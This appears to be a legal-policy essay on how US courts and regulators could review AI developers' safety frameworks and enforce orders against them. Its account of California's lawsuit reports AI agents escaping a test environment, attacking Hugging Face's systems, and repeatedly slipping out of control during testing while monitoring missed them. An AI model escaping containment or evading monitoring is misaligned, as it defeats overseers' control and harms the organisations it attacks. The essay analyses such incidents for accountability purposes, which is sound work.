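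Audits fit compliance review best, because the developer's framework gives the auditor a list of promises to check. Whether an audit goes further depends on how the auditor understands the job. If a framework promises "robust" testing, one auditor might check that the tests took place, while another might ask whether 60 attempts count as robust, which would be a reasons review. Neither would have a legal limit on risk to apply, unless the developer's framework contained one.

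California passed two laws on outside reviewers in 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that can assess AI systems and models "for safety and risk". AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

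Auditors under AB 1405 are therefore mainly compliance reviewers, and since SB 53 sets no limit on risk, an auditor checking compliance with it can't conclude that a model is too dangerous. A verification organisation that assesses safety has to judge the evidence, and perhaps the remaining risk as well. But as the Governor describes them, neither law requires a developer to submit its framework to such an assessment.

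### What California proposed in November 2026

The developers' accidents changed the politics of AI regulation. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of new models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, warned that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which are less able to pay for them, but he accepted that they might be necessary.

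In September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend how to require outside verification of the frameworks. Their November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to order emergency shutdowns.

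UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence or expertise. It also says the state should consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire their own reviewers.

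Under these proposals, a developer with a thin framework could no longer comply just by following it, because the state's standards would also apply. A reviewer could also examine evidence that developers are now allowed to redact to protect trade secrets or security.

American AI statutes don't settle how safe is safe enough, though they could move that decision to private verifiers. If a state standard required filters to block weapons advice "reliably", a verifier would have to turn that word into a test with a pass mark. A pass mark of at most one successful attack in 100 is a numerical limit, even if the legislature never voted on it. To avoid letting a private organisation set public policy in a technical appendix, the state could choose the pass mark itself or make verifiers publish and justify theirs.

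State standards would also give courts agency decisions to review. If an agency adopted a weak standard or accepted a verifier's poor report, someone with standing could ask a California court whether the agency had reasoned properly.

The recommendations aren't binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will inherit whatever they pass later.

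| | Compliance review | Reasons review | Outcome review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only of the developer's own claims and technical judgements | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for "unreasonable risk" |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Limited, as in California | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's task | Unlikely |
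| California, AB 1405 auditors | Yes | Only where state law calls for it | No |
| California, SB 813 verifiers | Possible | Possible | Possible, but without an order |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Yes, against state standards | Yes | Depends on the standards |

### Can a state make a company write down its risks?

The First Amendment limits what any of these laws can require, because it protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California (the Ninth Circuit) applied this principle to a duty to report risks.

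California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to write an assessment of each service that children were likely to use. The businesses had to identify how the service's design might harm children, including by showing them harmful content, and make a plan to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could demand a copy of the assessment. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued before the law took effect.

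The Ninth Circuit held that the assessments probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give an opinion on what content harms children, a contested subject, and then to act on it. This in effect made private businesses censor speech for the state, even though the reports were confidential. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that California had less restrictive ways to protect children. It kept the assessment duty on hold and sent most of the other issues back to the lower court.

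A developer could cite this ruling to challenge a law requiring it to assess catastrophic risk. People also disagree about whether a model might help kill thousands of people, and a framework states the company's opinion on that question. The argument is most plausible for weapons advice, where the danger comes from text the model produces.

California has a good defence of most of SB 53. The reports in *NetChoice* concerned the harm that speech might do to its readers, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The statute excludes information that is publicly available in similar form. Much of the required disclosure is a factual description of what the company does. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services.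 The only risk assessments developers must summarise are those their own frameworks call for.

This last feature protects the Act in court, but it also means that a thin framework may satisfy the Act. If California instead required every developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signatories, it would be requiring something much closer to an opinion. The duty to justify a change to a framework already comes fairly close to requiring one.

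The ruling therefore makes a law that only requires developers to give reasons legally riskier than one that requires them to act. A law that forbade release until a verifier had tested the safeguards would regulate conduct, and the developer would supply evidence to get permission. Vaping companies do this when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and courts don't usually treat such applications as forced speech. A ban on release might face a different objection if judges decided that a model's answers are protected speech.

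### Washington's attempts to displace state law

Congress could make these questions irrelevant by overriding the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then issued an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The Commerce Department's list was to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That argument succeeded in *NetChoice*. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

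A 269-page draft of a federal AI bill with provisions to override state law appeared in June 2026. OpenAI proposed its own plan for a federal law at about the same time. Thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* says the company wanted that law to resemble Illinois's SB 315 and to displace state laws on the same frontier risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release.

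The policy writer Dean Ball found the plan reasonable. He argued that having a civilian agency run the tests, mostly without classifying them, would keep testing from turning into a licensing system. But the evaluations would be hard to challenge, because a recommendation that a developer may ignore probably isn't a final decision that a federal court can review. If the federal evaluators overlooked an obvious danger, it might be impossible to challenge their reasoning in court, and California would have lost the power to require a second opinion.

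The effect of a federal law on California's rules would depend largely on its wording. A law that set only a minimum would let California add its own standards and verifiers, while one that displaced all state rules on frontier risks would block the November proposals before the legislature had voted on them. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law displaces it. It also lets state officials accept an equally strict federal incident-reporting scheme, but it has no similar provision for frameworks.

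## Can a court reach a weak framework through general law?

Someone can still sue a developer that has complied with every AI statute. American courts were deciding what counts as careless, misleading or dangerous to the public long before anyone wrote a safety framework, and they rarely had a number to apply. But many of these claims are available only after somebody has been hurt.

### An empty barge and two tugs without radios

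Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known American account of what "reasonable" means comes from a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug's crew had adjusted the lines holding a row of barges. One of the barges, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The man who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. If he had been there, he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

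In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who omits the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Hand put no figures into his formula. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and the January days were short.

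A court can use the formula without deciding how much risk is tolerable. Suppose monitoring all of a developer's test runs would cost $20 million a year, and a model escaping from a test would do $1 billion of damage. Monitoring is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an escape by at least two percentage points. If even the developer's most optimistic expert estimates a reduction of three points, leaving out the monitoring was careless by every expert's estimate.

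The formula helps least with catastrophes. If an escape would do $1 trillion of damage, the same monitoring is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an escape by at least 1 in 50,000, but nobody can say whether it does. Hand's test is also less strict than the British one, because an owner may leave out any precaution that costs more than it is expected to save.

Developers often defend themselves by saying that their rivals do the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard the weather forecasts by radio and taken shelter, but most tug owners did not yet supply radios. Hand held the two tugs responsible, reasoning that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new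 device.

A court could therefore use METR's survey of twelve frameworks as evidence against a developer, but matching the other frameworks might not protect it. Most of the twelve contain capability thresholds, so a company without any would have to explain why. If all twelve omitted a cheap and effective safeguard, a court could still find every company careless. That safeguard would have to be inexpensive and reasonably reliable, as Hand thought a suitable radio was, and few AI safeguards have a comparable record.

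### What an injured person has to prove

A claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that they suffered harm, and that the carelessness caused the harm. The last two are the hardest to prove in AI cases.

In most states, people who lose only money usually can't recover it by suing for negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled against businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because their claims involved no injury to people or damage to their property. Shops that lost a week's sales because an AI agent crashed their payment provider might lose a negligence suit for the same reason.

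Causation is even harder to prove when a criminal has used the model. The claimant has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model's help. Suppose a poisoner has a 4% chance of success alone and a 6% chance with the model. Only a third of the attacks that succeed with the model's help owe their success to it, since (6 − 4)/6 is about 33%. The developer has raised the risk by half, but the claimant loses because the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. To win on such figures alone, the claimant would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. A developer whose framework measures only how much its model adds to existing danger has already prepared much of this defence.

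The framework can help the claimant too. American courts generally let a jury treat a company's breach of its own safety rules as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Courts usually don't let a claimant use later repairs to prove earlier fault, because that could discourage companies from making them. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack would probably come under that rule.

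The existing negligence claims against OpenAI are about harm to people who used ChatGPT or were hurt by someone who did. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for negligence, deception and public nuisance, among other claims. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that people affected by a mass shooting in British Columbia have filed more than 30 lawsuits.

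In a negligence trial, the claimant can examine a developer's reasons in detail by demanding internal documents and questioning the people who approved the release. But the jury judges what the company did, so careless reasoning doesn't make a developer liable if its safeguards were adequate, and a well-written safety case may not protect it if they weren't. The prospect of a trial may make a company more careful beforehand, but it is a weak deterrent for the largest risks, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage.

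American judges can sometimes forbid a threatened wrong, but they are reluctant when the danger is uncertain. The Dutch standard of care used against Shell is more open to such claims. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. The groups are asking for a very broad outcome before the catastrophe they fear has happened. They will probably struggle to show standing, since everyone shares the risk they describe.

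### When a framework becomes a promise

A deception claim avoids some of these problems because it can be brought before an accident happens. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has long treated privacy policies as promises and could treat a published safety framework the same way.

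The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. It set out this rule in 1972 in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn remedy. A claim can therefore be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. This is reasons review, and it takes place before anyone is harmed. A developer that advertised a filter as stopping 99% of attacks, based on 60 failed attacks, would lack a reasonable basis whatever the filter's true success rate.

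The FTC expects more evidence when a false claim would do more harm, but it has applied this rule for decades without setting a general figure for how much evidence is enough.

A framework that business customers read before choosing a model may count as commercial speech, even if its developer objects that it is a policy document rather than an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a campaigner accused Nike of lying in press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike claimed the full protection that the First Amendment gives to public debate. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, because the company had made factual claims about its own operations to potential customers.

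Vague language is a better defence, because a customer can't easily prove that "robust" testing was a false description. A company can also avoid making false claims by promising nothing. For such cases the FTC has a second power, over "unfair" practices. It covers conduct likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

The hotel company Wyndham challenged that power after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham replied that no regulation had told it which security measures it needed, so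 punishing it for lacking them would be unfair.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that defence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that a court could find its conduct unfair under the statute. The statute required it to weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security, which is close to Hand's comparison. The judges acknowledged that some cases would be unclear, but Wyndham's was not one of them. The FTC had published a guide to data security in 2007, and after the second break-in the company could hardly have thought its security adequate.

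The ruling is good authority against the argument that nobody can enforce a duty of reasonable AI safety until someone publishes a precise standard. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not that Wyndham had broken the law, and the company settled that December. The judges also relied on the earlier break-ins. A developer whose agents have escaped several times is in much the same position as Wyndham, while one with no incidents could argue more plausibly that it had no warning.

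Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents before it accuses a company of anything, so it could learn a developer's reasoning early. The inquiry's effect will depend on what the agency asks and whether it acts on the answers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this law, and nobody else can sue under it.

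### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November 2026 he filed *People v. OpenAI*, which Reuters describes as the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Bonta has made allegations about why this happened and what OpenAI had told the public, but no court had ruled on them by late November.

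California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business. Bonta makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. The caption does not list SB 53 among the laws he is suing under, and the introduction does not mention it. SB 53 might still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets a court treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition.

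That law also bans unfair and fraudulent practices. To prove a fraudulent one, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Bonta objects to two kinds of assurance:

- that OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage;
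- that it carried out its experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta also says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

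Part of the claim would require compliance review. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted news report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one of them as the continuous monitoring that the Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI has admitted since the attack that its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. A judge would have to decide whether the framework had promised to monitor all of those runs.

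The complaint also contains material for a reasons review. Bonta alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also criticises the company for testing models without the protections it uses in released ones. OpenAI may have a good answer, because a model that refuses every hacking task will not reveal how well it can hack. The judge could more usefully ask why OpenAI thought its test environment and monitoring were strong enough to make up for the missing protections, without deciding how often an escape is acceptable.

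The nuisance claim is closer to outcome review. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety, and it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that testing without proper safeguards could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. The judge would have to weigh the potential harm against the benefit without a number for either.

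California courts have allowed ambitious nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Judges elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and warned against using nuisance law to regulate products. OpenAI could also argue that its agents attacked particular organisations rather than the public. Bonta answers that any service connected to the internet could be attacked next. He will need evidence for this claim about future risk.

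Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, give up any profits from them and remove the nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the lawsuit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. A separate difficulty is how precisely a judge would have to describe those measures.

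He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two companies would together owe $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading message or every person who received one, the penalty could be very large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of its deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants.

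OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The tug owners made a similar point about radios. This doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, though it is a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue and may bear on what the public could reasonably expect. Pusateri also told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions.

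Bonta sued only after an attack, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require him to wait for one. A court can stop a company that merely "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The state could therefore have challenged OpenAI's assurances in June if it had known they were misleading. It probably couldn't have known, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish enough for a prosecutor to find this kind of fault from outside. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, but he alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

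### The agreement OpenAI signed in 2025

Bonta already had another way to ask about OpenAI's safety decisions, because OpenAI began as a charity and California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, campaigners traced that power to a 1964 court ruling. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a company in which investors could hold ordinary shares. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* reports that Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety".

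Both officials let the restructuring go ahead that October after OpenAI made commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes Bonta's agreement as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee belongs to the non-profit parent. Under the terms announced in 2025, it can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would block it. The business's directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits on questions of safety.

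The committee comes closer than any other American arrangement to reviewing a developer's reasons before release. It can reject a poor argument without proving that the model is dangerous or relying on a numerical limit. If it approved a model after seeing only a summary of the tests, Bonta could ask whether it had carried out the review OpenAI promised, much as an English judge asked what the climate minister had seen.

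But the committee is part of OpenAI, and it was in place when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Its reviews are mostly secret. Outsiders probably can't enforce the agreement themselves, so they have to persuade Bonta to do it. The Economic Security Project describes a letter in which a coalition of campaign groups asked him to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments and whether the non-profit's oversight was independent enough. The agreement also covers only one developer. Bonta had leverage because a charity needed his consent, and he has no such leverage over a company that was never a charity.

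### What directors have to ask

Shareholders can sometimes sue a company's directors for failing to supervise it. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. So are both OpenAI defendants, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint. Delaware courts rarely punish directors for a bad business decision, but they do require directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and to respond to warnings.

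That duty had little force until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, which made almost nothing but ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes didn't indicate that directors had heard about them. Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to food safety inspections. Delaware's Supreme Court held that complying with some regulations didn't show that the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important risk, and let the case proceed.

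A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors accepted management's assurances and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the claim to continue. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

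An AI developer's board could hardly argue that the safety of its models is a minor matter. Directors who never see a safety case, or never hear that agents have escaped from tests, would be exposed to a claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors. Following a framework under SB 53 would not be a complete defense, because the court would also examine what the directors themselves had asked.

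Shareholders can also demand to see some company records before they sue, if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. The shareholder in the Blue Bell case did this. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. In principle, an investor can still use it to find out, before a model has hurt anyone, whether the board examined the decision to release it. Directors are much less likely to be liable at that stage, because a claim for poor oversight normally depends on a loss to the company.

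The duty requires directors to try to inform themselves, and courts find a breach only if the directors acted in bad faith. A board that reads a safety case and believes a bad argument has usually met it. If Anthropic's directors had seen the survey whose lowest answer covered every risk up to 50%, and had honestly found it reassuring, a shareholder who sued them would almost certainly lose.

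## How can a finding of inadequacy be enforced?

A court that found a developer's safety argument inadequate might simply order the developer to take reasonable precautions. In the United States, that order could be unenforceable. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down a similar order against LabMD, a medical laboratory.

### Why "reasonable" was too vague

LabMD tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 its billing manager installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on a work computer. The program exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC decided in 2016 that LabMD's security as a whole was poor enough to be an unfair practice, and ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order*, the programme had to include a risk assessment, reasonable safeguards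 against the risks identified, and adjustments after testing. LabMD had to work out for itself which safeguards would be reasonable.

Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly but cancelled the FTC's order because it did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. He imagined the FTC trying to enforce it. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes some safeguard that LabMD lacks, and LabMD's expert would testify that it doesn't. Nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding the safeguard to the order after the alleged breach. The FTC could come back the next year with another safeguard, and the court would end up managing LabMD's business.

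The penalties make this a question of fairness. A company that disobeys a court order is in contempt. Wiggin and Dana's *The LabMD Decision Reins in the FTC's Authority* notes that breaching an FTC order could cost up to $41,484 a day at the time. In another FTC case, the Southern District of Florida (2021) explained that civil contempt requires clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a lawful, unambiguous order it was able to obey.

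The rule is much older than data security. Federal procedure requires every injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) to describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail. In 1967 the Supreme Court overturned a contempt fine of $100,000 a day against a dockworkers' union in Philadelphia because the judge had told the union only to abide by an arbitrator's award, and nobody could say what that required.

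An order has to be more precise than the duty it enforces, because the next hearing is about whether to punish the company for disobeying it. This is compatible with the *Wyndham* ruling, which let the FTC sue a hotel company over unreasonable data security, since a vague duty can be enough to hold a company liable after a full trial.

Some lawyers thought the court had chosen a poor case for applying the rule. Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018) points out that the two sides had spent only six pages of their briefs on vagueness. Luib's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in its Data-Security Orders* says the FTC had used the same standard in its orders for nearly fifteen years. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* observes that the court did not discuss the "fencing in" doctrine, under which judges have long let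 the agency impose orders broader than the original offence. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

Still, any American judge drafting an order against an AI developer would face the problem Tjoflat described. He suggested that the FTC could have avoided it by basing its case on LimeWire and ordering LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. A judge could easily have checked whether LabMD had complied.

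### The FTC rewrites its orders

The FTC changed its orders the following year. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, cited the LabMD ruling and described what was new in seven orders from 2019. The orders required specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing security updates. Some also required tests for known weaknesses every four months and a simulated attack every year.

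The orders also set stricter requirements for the outside assessors who check compliance. Assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling and interviews, and could not just accept what managers told them. The FTC could approve or reject the assessor every two years. A senior manager had to certify compliance every year.

The new orders kept the vague requirement for a comprehensive programme suited to the company's risks, but they also named safeguards that a judge could enforce without deciding what the rest meant. Because the companies agreed to the orders as settlements, appeal courts have had little chance to rule on whether they are specific enough.

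An order can also restrict what a company claims. A court barred Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, which sold diet pills, from advertising weight loss without "competent and reliable scientific evidence", but the company ran similar advertisements again. The Eleventh Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, Inc., et al* (2019) records that the judge, agreeing with the FTC's expert, required randomised trials of the products themselves. Hi-Tech had not carried out any, and the sanctions came to about $40 million.

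That case supports vague orders less than it seems to. According to the Department of Justice (2020), the appeal court held that the company had waived its argument that the injunction was ambiguous, so it did not have to decide whether the phrase was clear. In *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission*, Crowell & Moring doubts that the FTC can enforce orders that don't specify how many tests a claim needs, or which kind. A careful drafter would therefore state the required number of tests in the order.

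### What the available orders can do

None of the orders in the table needs a figure for tolerable risk, though not every court or regulator can make all of them.

| Order | What it can specify | How compliance is checked | How it is evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which step of the justification fails | Usually nobody checks | The developer carries on |
| Quash and remit | The fault to correct before a new approval | A court, if someone challenges the new decision | The regulator approves the same framework with better-written reasons |
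| Remand without cancelling | The fault, and a date for a new decision | Progress reports to the court | Delay, because the old approval still applies |
| Deadline with a default consequence | The missing analysis, the date, and what follows if it is late or poor | The regulator assesses the new version | A thin revision on the last day, or repeated extensions |
| Conditional approval | Permitted users and uses, and events that end permission | Access logs and audits | A new product name, or a generous reading of a condition |
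| Fine | The past breach | Payment | The developer treats it as a business cost |
| Periodic penalty | One task, and a sum for each day or month it remains undone | Whether the task is done | Paying, or filing a token document to stop the clock |
| Court-appointed monitor | What the monitor may see, and when to report | The monitor's own inspections | Withholding information, or waiting for the term to end |
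| Suspension | What must stop, and what evidence would restart it | Server records and test purchases | Use inside the company, or release through an affiliate |

Cancelling an approval can make things worse if it removes the only safeguards in force. In July 2008 the D.C. Circuit cancelled an EPA rule on power station pollution because it was fundamentally flawed. That December the court restored the rule until the agency could replace it, since a flawed limit was better than none. The replacement did not take effect until 2015. A court that left a weak AI framework in place for the same reason should therefore set a deadline for replacing it.

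Periodic penalties work best when it is easy to tell whether the task has been done. In 2017 France's highest administrative court ordered the government to produce plans to clean up the air in several regions. Three years later it threatened a penalty of €10 million for every six months of delay, and it imposed the first €10 million in 2021 and another €20 million in 2022. The judges could measure the pollution against a legal limit. AI risk has no such limit, so a developer could submit almost any document and claim that the penalty should stop.

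A monitor can see more than a judge, but may lack the power to change much. After a gas explosion killed eight people in 2010, the Californian power company PG&E spent five years on probation, overseen by a federal judge and a monitor. During that time its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. As the probation ended in 2022, the judge called PG&E a continuing menace to California.

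Regulators have a precedent for suspending an AI system without a numerical standard. The FTC alleged that facial recognition in Rite Aid's pharmacies had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In a December 2023 settlement, the company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, and neither side had to say what rate of false alarms would have been acceptable.

Conditional approval gives a regulator more control before anything goes wrong. A proposed ballot initiative in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* would create a California commission to review AI companies' protection plans and issue, modify or revoke yearly certifications. The commission could also delay some increases in capability. This scheme would greatly reduce Tjoflat's problem, because a developer that needs a certificate usually has to show that it qualifies, whereas in contempt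 proceedings the regulator has to prove a breach.

### An order for the developer with 60 tests

The developer that claimed fewer than 1% of attacks get past its weapons filter had only 60 failed attempts to support this. An order to "test the filter adequately" would repeat the FTC's mistake. For a model that is not yet on the market, a court or regulator with the power to delay release could instead order the following:

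1. An outside tester, chosen by the regulator and paid by the developer, shall collect at least 10,000 different attacks and keep them secret from the developer. At least a tenth must run over conversations of 20 messages or more.
2. Within 60 days, the tester shall pick 2,000 of these at random and try them on the version customers will use. The filter passes if no more than 12 succeed.
3. The tester shall send the regulator a record of every attempt, and the developer may not edit it.
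4. Until the filter passes, the developer may not release the model, or any other model that relies on the same filter, except to testers the regulator has approved. It may not publish or transfer the model's weights, or claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.
5. If the filter fails, the developer may change it and have it tested once more, with newly collected attacks. If it fails again, the developer must withdraw the claim.
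6. The order ends 14 days after the regulator receives a passing result, unless the regulator shows a court that the tester broke these rules. It also ends if the developer withdraws the claim and the regulator accepts a justification for a higher figure.

The 1% in this order comes from the developer. If the filter's true rate were exactly 1%, it would have only about a 4% chance of passing.

A run of 299 attempts without a success would also support the claim and would take less time, but a good filter would often fail that test. If only 0.5% of attacks succeed, half the claimed rate, the filter would pass the shorter test about 22% of the time and the longer one about 79% of the time. At an hour per attempt, the 2,000 attempts in the longer test would take ten testers about five weeks.

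The limit on retests also matters, because a developer that could run the test ten times and report only the best result would have about a one in three chance of passing with a true rate of 1%.

Picking attacks at random from the tester's collection addresses the problem of near-identical rewordings, but it can't show that the collection resembles what real attackers will do. The parties would have to argue about that before the judge signs the order, which is better than arguing about it in contempt proceedings.

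For a model already in use, the fourth term would need to be milder. The regulator might limit biology and chemistry questions to customers whose identity the developer has checked, and leave the rest of the service unchanged.

American enforcers would currently struggle to find legal authority for the whole order. The FTC or a state prosecutor could seek a ban on the unsupported claim, but blocking the release because of that claim would stretch the fencing-in doctrine a long way. California's SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. The European Commission could get much of the order by agreement, since it can make a developer's own commitments binding.

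### California's emergency shutdown

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes a more drastic order that would let state officials halt a model immediately, before a judge has looked at the evidence. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

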